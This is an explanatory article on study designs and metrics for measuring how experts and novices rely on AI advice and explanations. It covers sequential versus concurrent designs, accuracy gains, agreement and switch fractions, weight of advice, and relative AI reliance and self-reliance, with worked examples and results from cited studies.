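# Measuring appropriate reliance when experts and novices use AI explanations

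## What a study of AI explanations compares

Appropriate reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means following an AI system's advice when it is right and disregarding it when it is wrong. Researchers use the term when studying people who make decisions with AI advice, such as a radiologist reading an X-ray with software that flags suspicious areas, or a teacher grading work after seeing a language model's suggested mark. The system makes mistakes and the person makes the final decision, so the quality of that decision depends largely on whether the person can tell good advice from bad.

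Developers often add an explanation to an AI's answer in the hope that people who see the reasons for the answer will notice when those reasons are bad. An explanation is whatever appears with the answer to justify it, such as a few sentences of reasoning, highlighted words or a heatmap laid over an image. Experts and novices might respond to explanations differently. An expert can check the reasoning against what they already know, while a novice may have more to learn from it but be less able to question it. Researchers test these ideas in experiments that share a basic design, and what they can conclude from a result depends on the details of that design.

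### One trial, step by step

Psychologists use a judge-advisor framework to study how people take advice from one another. A "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* how researchers later applied this study design to AI advice, with a surge of such studies around 2020.

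Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ran a typical study with 200 people recruited online. Each participant reads a hotel review, decides whether it is genuine or fake, and rates their confidence. They then see the AI's verdict, and half of the participants also see the words that most influenced it highlighted in the text. The participant keeps or changes their first answer and rates their confidence again. They do this for sixteen reviews without being told which answers were right. The researchers know which reviews are fake because crowd workers wrote the fake ones for an earlier dataset. For each review, the researchers record the item, the participant's first answer, the AI's answer, the participant's final answer and the correct answer.

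Baseline accuracy (*h*) is the share of items that a person or group gets right without the AI, about 55% in this case. AI accuracy (*a*) is the share of the study's items that the AI gets right, which can differ greatly from its usual accuracy. The classifier that Schemmer and colleagues used is right on 86% of reviews in general. At that rate, it would have erred on about two reviews in sixteen, leaving participants very little wrong advice to reject, so the researchers picked reviews on which it was right exactly half the time.

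This kind of comparison suits an AI that gives one verdict on one item. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that it fits chat models less well, because people go back and forth with them, an answer may be partly right, and the model's influence can spread over a conversation with no single moment of advice. The few language-model studies they cite use only true-or-false judgements, for which the comparison still works.

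### Who answers first

The hotel-review study has a sequential design, in which the person answers alone, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. In a concurrent design, the AI's answer is on the screen from the start, so there is no record of what the person would have said without it.

Without a participant's own answer from before they saw the AI's, a study can overestimate how often people follow bad advice. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 non-tutors to judge whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective, and showed them a verdict from the language model GPT-4 from the start. They counted a wrong answer as over-reliance if the AI was also wrong on that item. Tutors who saw the verdict without an explanation were wrong on 66% of the items the AI got wrong, but the tutors were also wrong on 52% of those items in a condition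 with no AI. Much of what looks like following bad advice is therefore people making the AI's mistake on their own. Researchers running a concurrent study can estimate how often this happens on average by adding a block of unaided items, as Chen and colleagues did, but they cannot tell on which aided items it happened.

The sequential design avoids this problem, but people who have committed to an answer may stick to it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two designs with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output at once. The other eight entered a provisional diagnosis first, and after seeing the AI's output they changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgements, about 5% of those on which they and the AI had disagreed. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its output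 from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who made a provisional diagnosis first. On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, those who saw the AI's output at once were more accurate when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%).

The groups were tiny and the gaps small, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The direction is believable, though, because in the literature that *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reviews, people also anchor on the AI more often when it goes first. When people go first, they seem to anchor on their own judgment more firmly in some tasks than in others. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts settled on average about halfway between their own baseline estimate and the AI's, rather than changing almost nothing.

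Both orders therefore influence the measured effect of an explanation. In a sequential study, participants have already decided when they see the explanation, and changing a decision is harder than informing one. A null result there does not rule out an effect when the AI's answer comes first. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) add in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that many real decisions have no unaided stage, which is partly why they prefer the concurrent design.

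### Three conditions, and the two that isolate the explanation

A full study has three conditions: no AI, the AI's answer alone, and the AI's answer with an explanation. Gomez, Breininger and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals*, tested all three with 87 optometrists, who had to decide whether a patient needed to see a glaucoma specialist within three months, within a year, or not for now. The optometrists got 51% of cases right without AI and 58% with the AI's recommendation alone. They got 60% right when the recommendation came with a list of the three factors that counted most, and 62% when it came with a scorecard showing how the AI arrived at it.

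Of the eleven-point difference between the first and last of these figures, seven points came with the bare recommendation. At most, the remaining two to four points are due to the explanation, and that difference was not statistically significant. Practice may account for some of the seven points, because every optometrist did the unaided cases first, whereas the three AI conditions came in random order. Gomez and colleagues also chose only cases on which their two AI models gave the same recommendation, so the quality of the advice could not differ between the AI conditions.

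*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses the term "behavioural value" for this average difference in accuracy with and without an explanation. Few studies of experts make it possible to calculate the difference, according to Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. Many compare explained AI with people working alone, or confound the explanation with other factors. Senoner and colleagues gave factory workers at Siemens, and radiologists in a second experiment, the same AI score either alone or with a heatmap. The heatmap raised performance by 7.7 points among the factory workers and 4.7 among the radiologists. Neither experiment included a no-AI condition, which would be needed to show whether participants did better with the AI than without it.

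Some researchers make the comparison within a single trial. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) answered alone, again after seeing the AI's prediction, and again after seeing the explanation. This isolates the explanation's effect within one person, but it requires people to commit to an answer twice before they see the explanation.

Even a clean comparison doesn't show how the explanation worked. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), so the gain cannot have come from catching the AI's errors. Researchers have to sort the trials to see where a gain comes from.

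### The eight outcomes

The first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, lists what each combination counts as under three views of reliance.

| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Kind of case | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
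|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correctable | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Correctable | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | At-risk | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | At-risk | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
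| Right | Right | Right | Both right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Both right | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Both wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Both wrong | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |

A case is correctable when the person's first answer was wrong and the AI is right, so the advice can fix the mistake. A case is at-risk when the person's first answer was right and the AI is wrong, so the advice can lead them to switch to a wrong answer.

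Under the traditional view, reliance is judged only by whether the AI was right and whether the person ended up right. This doesn't require a first answer, so it can be used in a concurrent study. But as the tutors' figures show, it counts people as over-reliant even when they were already wrong before seeing the AI's answer and the AI only confirmed their mistake.

Schemmer and colleagues introduced the appropriateness view to avoid that. They find it ethically important whether the AI talked someone out of a right answer or the person could not have solved the case anyway. They keep only the correctable and at-risk cases, and score people by the share of each that they end up getting right (relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance). They drop the other four rows because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves when all three answers match, and because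 it is doubtful that a final answer that differs from both earlier ones reflects reliance at all. This reasoning holds for two-way choices such as genuine or fake. With three options, as in the glaucoma study, a person and an AI can both be wrong and still disagree, so the "both wrong" rows include some cases where the person really did choose between their own answer and the AI's.

The dominance view, which Raees and Papangelis take from Cabitza and colleagues, keeps all eight rows and concerns whether the AI's influence on the person did good or harm. Switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one is "beneficial over-reliance" under this view but correct AI reliance under the appropriateness view. Rates of over-reliance in two papers may therefore be based on quite different trials.

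### Trust is an attitude

Many studies also ask participants how much they trust the AI. Trust is an attitude, the belief that the system will help in a situation where things could go wrong, whereas reliance is a behaviour that researchers can observe in participants' answers. People can rely on advice without trusting its source. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who does not trust the bank's adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. Schoeffer and colleagues go further, arguing that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence also affects the decision.

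Explanations can also change reliance without changing reported trust. Highlighting words in the hotel reviews barely affected trust ratings (4.45 without, 4.40 with, on a seven-point scale), but the share of correctable cases that participants corrected rose from 30% to 39%. In the glaucoma study, the optometrists' trust ratings did not differ between the AI conditions either, but they accepted 92% of wrong recommendations that came with a list of factors and 77% of those that came without any explanation. The glaucoma result is weak evidence because each person saw only one wrong recommendation in each condition. Still, trust ratings alone would have shown no effect of the explanations in either study.

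### Experts, novices and moderation

Researchers distinguish experts from novices in several ways. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 studies of healthcare professionals in *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* and found that researchers mostly used years of experience or level of training. The threshold for seniority can be low. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* classifies clinicians with one to three years of experience as junior and those with four to seven as senior. Chen and colleagues used professional training. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) compares high-skill and low-skill players in a question-answering contest, and *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) counts people as experts if they consider themselves experts. These criteria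 may select different people, and the people they classify as experts may not be more accurate than the others.

Whatever the criterion, the claim of interest is usually moderation, meaning that the explanation's effect differs between experts and novices. Statisticians call this an interaction, a difference between two differences. In the tutoring study, adding written reasoning to the AI's verdict raised the tutors' accuracy from 70.3% to 72.6%, a gain of 2.3 points, and the non-tutors' from 74.2% to 74.8%, a gain of 0.6. The moderation is the difference between those gains, 1.7 points in the tutors' favour. With fewer than fifty people in each group and standard deviations of 9 to 13 points, a difference this size could easily be chance.

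To learn whether AI helps one group more than another, a study should test whether the change in accuracy differs between the groups. A common mistake is to only compare the groups within each condition. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between tutors and non-tutors without AI, but non-tutors were significantly more accurate when the AI's verdict came with highlighting (76.2% to 70.7%). Those two results don't establish that non-tutors benefited more from the AI. When the researchers tested directly whether having the AI's help, in any form, raised one group's accuracy more than the other's, they found no significant interaction (*p* = 0.34).

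There is little suitable evidence to apply such a test to. Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments published since 2018 that used objective measures of appropriate reliance, and kept 22 of 729 search results. Ten of these took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Twenty used a sequential design and four a concurrent one (some used both). All but two of the 22 used novices, mostly crowd workers, often on tasks unrelated to anything they knew about.

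Researchers do test experts, but Raees and Papangelis left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, which are the main measures in studies of doctors. Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 medical studies, of which 34 looked at expertise and 33 measured performance, mostly as accuracy. Only 18 recorded what clinicians did with the AI's advice, and two of those measured how often clinicians agreed with the advice when it was wrong.

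## Accuracy gains, agreement and switching rates

Most researchers who test AI explanations start with accuracy, because explanations are usually meant to improve decisions. In 16 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, researchers reported how accurate participants' final answers were. In eight, they reported how often participants agreed with the AI, and in eight, how often participants switched to its answer. These figures are easy to calculate because researchers do not have to judge whether each change of mind was a good one. But people who treat the AI's advice in the same way can get very different scores.

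### Three ways to calculate a gain

An accuracy gain is one accuracy minus another, and studies differ in which two they compare.

In a sequential study, researchers can subtract the accuracy of a person's first answers from the accuracy of their final answers. Someone who gets 12 of 20 items right alone and 14 right after seeing the AI's answers has gained 10 percentage points. Differences in ability or difficulty cannot produce this gain, because it compares the same person on the same items. But people sometimes notice their own mistakes on a second look, and they may try less hard the first time if they know they will answer again. Either would make the AI look more helpful than it was. Researchers would need a group that answers twice without any advice to measure how much.

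The gain between conditions is accuracy with the AI minus accuracy in a condition without it. Researchers running a concurrent study have to use this gain instead, because participants don't give a first answer. The eleven-point improvement of the optometrists who saw the AI's scorecard is one example. The two accuracies usually come from different items or different people, so the gain can include differences in how hard the items were. Only about five of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis compare advice with no advice.

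The explanation effect is accuracy in the explanation condition minus accuracy in the answer-only condition. For the optometrists, it was four points at most. In a sequential study, researchers can compare gains rather than final accuracies. Suppose people who see explanations go from 60% to 72%, while people who see only the AI's answers go from 64% to 72%. Both groups end at the same accuracy, but people with explanations improved by 12 points and the others by 8. Nobody had seen an explanation when they gave their first answers, so if the researchers assigned people at random, the four-point gap at the start is due to chance, and comparing gains adjusts for it.

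The explanation effect can be positive even when the AI makes people less accurate. If, compared with working alone, the AI's answers lower people's accuracy by six points without explanations and by two points with them, the explanation effect is plus four points.

### One gain in three units

Researchers can also express the same gain in several ways. Suppose people get 60% of items right on their own (*h*) and 70% right with the AI (*f*, for final accuracy), while the AI alone gets 80% right (*a*).

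| Expression | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | *f* − *h* | 10 points |
| Share of errors removed | (*f* − *h*) ÷ (1 − *h*) | 25% |
| Share of the distance to the AI's accuracy closed | (*f* − *h*) ÷ (*a* − *h*) | 50% |

All three are correct, but a reader who sees only one could think the AI helped a little or a lot, depending on which one it is. Percentage points are the easiest to interpret because they give the number of extra right decisions per hundred, but they don't account for how much room for improvement there was.

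The share of errors removed takes account of a person's starting accuracy, but it can make a very small change look large. Someone who goes from 96% to 98% has halved their errors by getting two more items right in every hundred. In a study with twenty items per person, that is less than one more correct item each.

The share of the distance closed compares the gain with what people would have gained by copying the AI every time. The share can exceed 100%, because people who follow the AI's right advice and reject some of its wrong advice can be more accurate than the AI. It becomes unstable when the person and the AI are about equally accurate. For example, if *h* is 78% and *a* is 80%, a gain of one point closes 50% of the distance and a gain of three points closes 150%. When the person is more accurate than the AI, the denominator is negative, so an improvement produces a negative share.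 The share also depends on which items the researchers chose. If they had chosen items that the AI got right 90% of the time, the same ten-point gain would have closed only a third of the distance.

Readers can calculate all three if a paper gives *h*, *f* and *a* for each group. This matters most when the groups have different baselines, because which group seems to have gained more can then depend on the unit.

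### Following more or overriding more

In a yes/no task, a person who sees the AI's advice can end up right in only two ways, by following right advice or by overriding wrong advice. Schoeffer and colleagues build a framework on this fact. They call following the advice "adherence" and count each kind of behaviour as a share of all decisions:

*final accuracy = correct adherence + correct overrides*

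In their example, a person makes ten decisions with an AI that is right on seven of them. The person gets seven right by following all ten recommendations and three right by overriding them all. If they follow exactly seven, they get all ten right when those are the seven correct recommendations, but only four right when those include all three wrong ones. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a similar range, from 33% to 100% accuracy, when people follow two-thirds of the advice of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time.

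Two explanations can therefore raise accuracy equally while changing behaviour in opposite directions. Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical explanations and an AI that is again right 70% of the time. The table applies their formulas to 100 decisions.

| Per 100 decisions | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice followed | 50 | 30 | 90 |
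| Right advice followed | 35 | 30 | 60 |
| Wrong advice overridden | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| Wrong advice followed | 15 | 0 | 30 |
| Right advice overridden | 35 | 40 | 10 |
| Right final decisions | 50 | 60 | 60 |

Both explanations raise accuracy by ten points, but accuracy alone does not show how differently they affect people's reliance on the AI. People who see explanation A catch all of the AI's mistakes but also reject a lot of its good advice. People who see explanation B catch none of the mistakes, and their accuracy improves only because they follow the AI more. Explanation A therefore suits a hospital that wants its doctors to act as a check on the AI, while explanation B would defeat that purpose.

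The accuracy gain from a merely persuasive explanation depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose an explanation makes people follow both right and wrong advice ten percentage points more often, without helping them tell one from the other. If the AI is right on 70 of 100 items, people gain seven right decisions and lose three, so their accuracy rises by four points. If the AI is right on 90 items, accuracy rises by eight points, and if it is right on 50, accuracy doesn't change. This kind of persuasion could therefore account for the whole accuracy gain in a study with a highly accurate AI, but it could not have raised accuracy in the hotel-review study, where the AI was right on exactly half of the reviews.

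Readers can often check this themselves, because in a yes/no task they can calculate how often each of the four kinds of behaviour occurred from the AI's accuracy, the share of advice that people followed (adherence) and their final accuracy. Correct adherence, for instance, is (*final accuracy* + *adherence* + *AI accuracy* − 1) / 2.

Schoeffer and colleagues did this for two published experiments. In one, people saw either static or interactive explanations from an AI that was right about 67% of the time. With static explanations, they followed 86% of its advice. They overrode right advice in 10.0% of all decisions and wrong advice in 4.1%, but most of that gap arose because there was twice as much right advice to override. They overrode about 15% of the right advice and 13% of the wrong advice, so they could barely tell the two apart. Their accuracy was 61.5%, compared with an expected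 62.5% for someone who followed 86% of the advice at random.

In the other experiment, the AI was right 57% of the time. People who saw no explanation overrode about half of its wrong advice and a third of its right advice, so they had some ability to spot its mistakes. Explanations that highlighted only task-relevant features made people follow slightly more advice (61.0%, up from 59.6%) and override less of the wrong advice (45%). Accuracy fell from 59.5% to 56.9% because the extra advice people followed was mostly wrong.

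To summarise such results in one number, Schoeffer and colleagues propose a "quality of reliance" score, *Q*. It is 0 if people's accuracy is the lowest possible for the share of advice they followed, and 1 if it is the highest. Explanation A in the table scores 1 and explanation B scores 0. The people with static explanations score 0.29, and those without explanations in the other experiment score 0.53.

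*Q* can depend on the AI's accuracy, although Schoeffer and colleagues consider it comparable across studies because, in their view, it does not. When people follow advice more often than the AI is right, as both of these groups did, someone who follows at random gets an expected *Q* of 1 − *a*, which is 0.33 for the AI with static explanations and 0.43 for the other AI. Some of the gap between 0.29 and 0.53 is therefore due to the AIs. A *Q* score means little without the matching chance score, but the conclusion still holds here because the group with static explanations did slightly worse than chance and the other group did better.

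The framework was designed for concurrent studies, in which "following" the AI means only that a person's answer matches the AI's. Someone who never looked at the advice would still match it on many items.

### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gives formulas for the common measures of how people respond to advice. The study's 249 participants read a short passage, chose one of four answers to a logic question about it, saw the AI's choice and then chose again. The AI was right on four of every six questions. The table also includes the formula from *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) for weight of advice, a measure for numerical estimates.

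| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | final answers that match the AI's ÷ all answers |
| Switch fraction | answers changed to the AI's ÷ answers that at first differed from the AI's |
| Accuracy on initial disagreement | right final answers on items of initial disagreement ÷ all items of initial disagreement |
| Weight of advice | (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate) |

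Suppose a person answers 20 yes/no questions and at first disagrees with the AI on eight. The AI is right on five of these, and the person switches to its answer on three of them. The AI is wrong on the other three, and the person switches on one. They switched on four of the eight disagreements, so their switch fraction is 50%. Five of their eight final answers are right, so their accuracy on initial disagreement is 62.5%. Their final answers match the AI's on 16 of the 20 questions, so their agreement fraction is 80%, but they had already given the same answer as the AI on 12 of those 16 before seeing it.

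Ibrahim and colleagues point out that agreement does not distinguish people who took the AI's advice from people who would have given the same answer anyway. The switch fraction avoids this problem by excluding items where the first answer already matched the advice. But it counts switches from right to wrong the same as switches from wrong to right, so a high value could mean that people are sensible or that they are gullible.

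Five of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed report accuracy on initial disagreement, which depends on whether the person or the AI was right. This measure combines gains from good switches with losses from bad ones. A person who always switches and a person who never switches can get the same score if the AI is right on half of their disagreements. In a task with more than two options, such as the logic questions, some disagreements are between two wrong answers, so even someone with perfect judgement about whom to believe could not reach 100%.

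The logic study also shows how accuracy and reliance can be hard to separate. After each set of six questions, participants estimated how many they had answered correctly with the AI's help. He et al. found that participants who overestimated their score relied less on the AI, which they attribute to an inflated view of one's own ability. That may be right, but the AI was usually correct, so participants who rejected its advice would tend to score lower, making their estimates more likely to be too high. Rejecting advice could therefore have caused some of the overestimation.

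Weight of advice measures how far someone moves towards the AI's estimate. If a person values a painting at $200, the AI says $300 and the person settles on $240, they have moved 40% of the way, so the weight is 0.4. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. In a yes/no task, people who disagree with the AI can only keep their answer or switch to the AI's, so the average weight equals the switch fraction. Ibrahim and colleagues note that weight of advice is the only one of the usual measures that also works for numerical estimates.

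The ratio can be extreme when the advice is close to the first estimate. If a person first estimates $200, the AI suggests $202 and the person settles on $210, the weight is 5. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a study of forecasts made with advice from humans and AI systems, excludes cases in which the advice was within five units of the first forecast, and sets weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1. Calculated this way, the average weight on a human expert's advice was 0.44. A statistical model of how people combined their own forecast with the expert's gave an estimate of 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.71. The two figures are compatible, but a difference of that size between an explanation condition and an answer-only condition could easily be mistaken for an effect. Studies that use weight of advice need to apply the same exclusions in every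 condition and report them.

An average weight can also hide how individuals responded, since it is 0.5 both when everyone moves halfway toward the AI's answer and when half of the people copy the AI and the other half ignore it. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* therefore measures separately how often people changed their answer and how far they moved when they did. Like the switch fraction, the weight does not show whether the advice was good.

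### What the measures give for people who ignore the AI

A simple way to test a measure of reliance is to apply it to people who ignore the AI. Suppose that experts and novices both ignore the AI in a yes/no task. Experts and the AI each get 80% of the items right, and novices get 50%, which is no better than guessing. Suppose too that people's errors are independent of the AI's, meaning that people are no more likely to be wrong on the items the AI gets wrong than on any others.

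| | Experts (*h* = 80%) | Novices (*h* = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both right, per 100 items | 64 | 40 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 10 |
| Only the person right | 16 | 10 |
| Only the AI right | 16 | 40 |
| Agreement fraction | 68% | 50% |
| Switch fraction | 0% | 0% |
| Accuracy on initial disagreement | 50% | 20% |
| Wrong when the AI is wrong | 20% | 50% |
| Wrong when the AI is right | 20% | 50% |

The experts agree with the AI on 68% of items because two parties who are usually right will usually give the same answer. In general, the agreement to expect without any reliance is

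*h* × *a* + (1 − *h*) × (1 − *a*)

*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) describes the same relationship between a person and a human adviser. Agreement rises linearly with the adviser's accuracy, and the slope depends on the person's own accuracy. Someone who guesses agrees half of the time, however accurate the adviser is. A researcher who compared agreement fractions would therefore conclude that the experts relied on the AI more than the novices did, even though neither group relied on it.

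The most common measure of over-reliance leads to the opposite mistake. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, define over-reliance as the share of items with wrong AI advice on which the person's final answer is wrong, and under-reliance as the same share for items with correct AI advice. By this definition, the novices over-rely on half of the AI's wrong advice and the experts on a fifth, even though nobody has followed any advice.

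The over-reliance rate is a person's error rate on the items the AI gets wrong, and the under-reliance rate is their error rate on the items it gets right. People who make more mistakes therefore tend to have higher rates of both, however they use the advice. This complicates a result from Ma and colleagues, whose 94 participants judged from short profiles whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants whose confidence matched their accuracy poorly had higher rates of over-reliance (a correlation of 0.34) and under-reliance (0.40). Ma and colleagues interpret this as a sign that misplaced confidence leads to bad decisions about advice. But if these participants were also worse at the task, they would have had higher rates of both even if they had ignored the AI.

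*Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses a stricter definition. It considers only items on which the person and the AI initially disagreed, and counts over-reliance when the person switches to the AI's wrong answer. By this definition, the experts and novices in the example both correctly score zero. Researchers need a first answer to apply the definition, so concurrent studies cannot use it. Ma and colleagues collected first answers but did not use them in their formulas for over-reliance and under-reliance.

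Accuracy on initial disagreement also fails the test. It is 50% for the experts and 20% for the novices, because the novices are wrong more often when they disagree with the AI. If everyone always switched to the AI's answer instead, the experts would still score 50% and the novices would score 80%.

The switch fraction is the only measure in the table that correctly gives zero for both groups. But once people do use the advice, a difference in switch fraction between experts and novices is hard to interpret. The AI is right in 16 of the experts' 32 disagreements with it and in 40 of the novices' 50, so with perfect judgement about when to switch, experts would have a switch fraction of 50% and novices 80%. That 30-point gap could be mistaken for gullibility among novices or stubbornness among experts, even though both groups would be switching only when the AI was right.

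### Subtracting the errors people make anyway

Researchers can use a no-AI condition to correct the "wrong when the AI is wrong" measure. They look only at items that the AI gets wrong and calculate

*excess errors = error rate with the AI − error rate without the AI*

In the example, this is 50% minus 50% for the novices and 20% minus 20% for the experts. Both equal zero, so the apparent over-reliance disappears.

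The two error rates must come from the same items, because items that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. Without AI, the tutors whom Chen and colleagues tested were wrong on 30% of all items, but on 52% of the items that the AI got wrong. Subtracting the overall rate of 30% would have attributed to the AI many mistakes that the tutors made without it. Since people usually remember an item they have already judged, researchers can show each item with the AI's answer to some participants and without it to others.

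The same subtraction works for correct advice. On items the AI gets right, the error rate without the AI minus the error rate with it is the share of decisions that the advice corrected. This share is zero for both groups in the example. The uncorrected measure was partly valid here, because people who ignore correct advice are under-relying on it. But the novices had a higher rate than the experts only because they had more mistakes to correct.

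Researchers who only want to measure an explanation's effect within one group can often skip the correction. If they compare the explanation and answer-only conditions on the same items, the mistakes people would have made anyway are in both error rates and cancel out. The correction matters when researchers want to say how much a group over-relies, or which of two groups over-relies more.

The result can be very imprecise because studies tend to include few items that the AI gets wrong. The participants in *Are You Really Sure?* judged twenty profiles, and the AI was wrong on five of them. One person's over-reliance rate can therefore change only in steps of 20 percentage points, and a difference between two such rates is even noisier. Even with many participants, a result based on five items may reflect something odd about those five.

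Subtraction also leaves one effect of baseline accuracy in place, because a more accurate group has more right answers to lose. Suppose the experts and novices now pay attention to the AI and are equally easy to mislead, so that when the AI is wrong, each group gives up a quarter of the right answers it would otherwise have given. On those items, the experts' error rate rises from 20% to 40%, and the novices' from 50% to 62.5%. The novices over-rely more by the uncorrected measure, at 62.5% against 40%. After subtraction, the experts appear to over-rely more, with 20 points of excess errors against 12.5.

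Dividing the excess by each group's unaided accuracy on those items gives 20 ÷ 80 for the experts and 12.5 ÷ 50 for the novices, or 25% for both. This calculation assumes that wrong advice never prompts anyone to correct their own mistake, and it gives only a group average. A researcher who has each person's first answer can count directly how many right answers people gave up.

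## Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues used counts of this kind to build two measures, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten report RAIR and nine report RSR.

*RAIR = correctable cases the person ends up getting right ÷ all correctable cases*

*RSR = at-risk cases in which the person keeps the right answer ÷ all at-risk cases*

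### Counting both on ten trials

Suppose a person answers ten yes/no questions, sees the AI's answer to each, and answers again.

| Trial | First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Kind of case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Right | Right | Correctable |
| 2 | Wrong | Right | Right | Correctable |
| 3 | Wrong | Right | Right | Correctable |
| 4 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Correctable |
| 5 | Right | Wrong | Right | At-risk |
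| 6 | Right | Wrong | Right | At-risk |
| 7 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | At-risk |
| 8 | Right | Right | Right | Both right |
| 9 | Right | Right | Right | Both right |
| 10 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Both wrong |

The person corrected three of the four correctable cases, so their RAIR is 75%. They kept two of the three right answers that the AI contradicted, so their RSR is 67%. Someone with perfect judgement would score 100% on both, but Schemmer and colleagues do not expect anyone to do this in practice, because some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could spot.

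A person who ignores the AI has a RAIR of 0% and an RSR of 100%, whatever their baseline accuracy. Their agreement fraction and usual over-reliance rate, by contrast, vary with that accuracy. A person who always copies the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%. Someone who switches to the AI's answer on a random 30% of disagreements can expect a RAIR of 30% and an RSR of 70%.

In all three cases, the two rates add up to 100%. An RSR of 70% therefore means little on its own, since the person could be good at spotting bad advice or could just seldom change their mind. A sum well above 100% is a sign that the person can tell good advice from bad, and some researchers base a single score on it.

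*Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), the workshop paper that introduced the measures, uses a different benchmark of 50%, the expected score of someone who tosses a coin at every disagreement. It calls a RAIR below 50% under-reliance and an RSR below 50% over-reliance. This describes which way people lean, but a person with a RAIR of 45% and an RSR of 95% falls short of the benchmark on RAIR, even though they judge advice far better than someone who scores 55% on both.

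### What the measures miss when person and AI agree

Trials 8 to 10 count towards neither measure, which prevents a confusion that the workshop paper illustrates. In its example, an AI is right on ten items and wrong on ten, and a person's first answers are right on ten of the twenty. If eight of those right answers happen to fall on items that the AI also gets right, the person will do very well on "correct advice" without having judged any advice.

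However, the exclusion would remove about two-thirds of the trials from the experts in the earlier example, who ignored the AI but still agreed with it on 68% of items.

Explanations can also help or hurt in those trials. In the ten trials above, the person goes from five right answers to eight. Disagreements account for a net gain of two (three answers corrected, one lost), and the third comes from trial 10, where the person's first answer and the AI's were both wrong. The highlighted words might have been so irrelevant that the person reconsidered. An explanation that exposes a shared mistake is very useful, but it affects neither RAIR nor RSR.

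False reassurance is harder to detect. A doctor who has missed a fracture may stop looking after seeing a convincing AI explanation of why there is none. Their answer is wrong both before and after the explanation, so no measure based on answers alone can detect the harm.

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, use confidence ratings to include some of these otherwise excluded trials. They count a trial as appropriate reliance if the person and the AI are both right and the person becomes more confident, or if both are wrong and the person keeps their answer but becomes less confident. This requires a confidence rating before and after each piece of advice, and people may become more confident just from considering an item twice.

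### The hotel-review experiment

Schemmer and colleagues expected explanations to raise RAIR, because someone who got an item wrong has to learn something before they can see why the AI is right. They give the example of a child who has only ever seen big dogs and mistakes a small one for a rat until the AI points out its doglike features. They did not predict whether explanations would raise or lower RSR. An explanation that makes no sense might help people notice wrong advice, but people might also take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent.

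They analysed 199 of the 200 participants. Of these, 100 saw only the AI's verdict and 99 also saw the highlighted words. Everyone first did two practice reviews with feedback, then earned 12 cents for each correct decision on the sixteen that followed. Nobody was told how accurate the AI was.

| | Answer only | Highlighted words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% | +9.3 points (*p* = 0.05) |
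| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% | −2.4 points (*p* = 0.54) |
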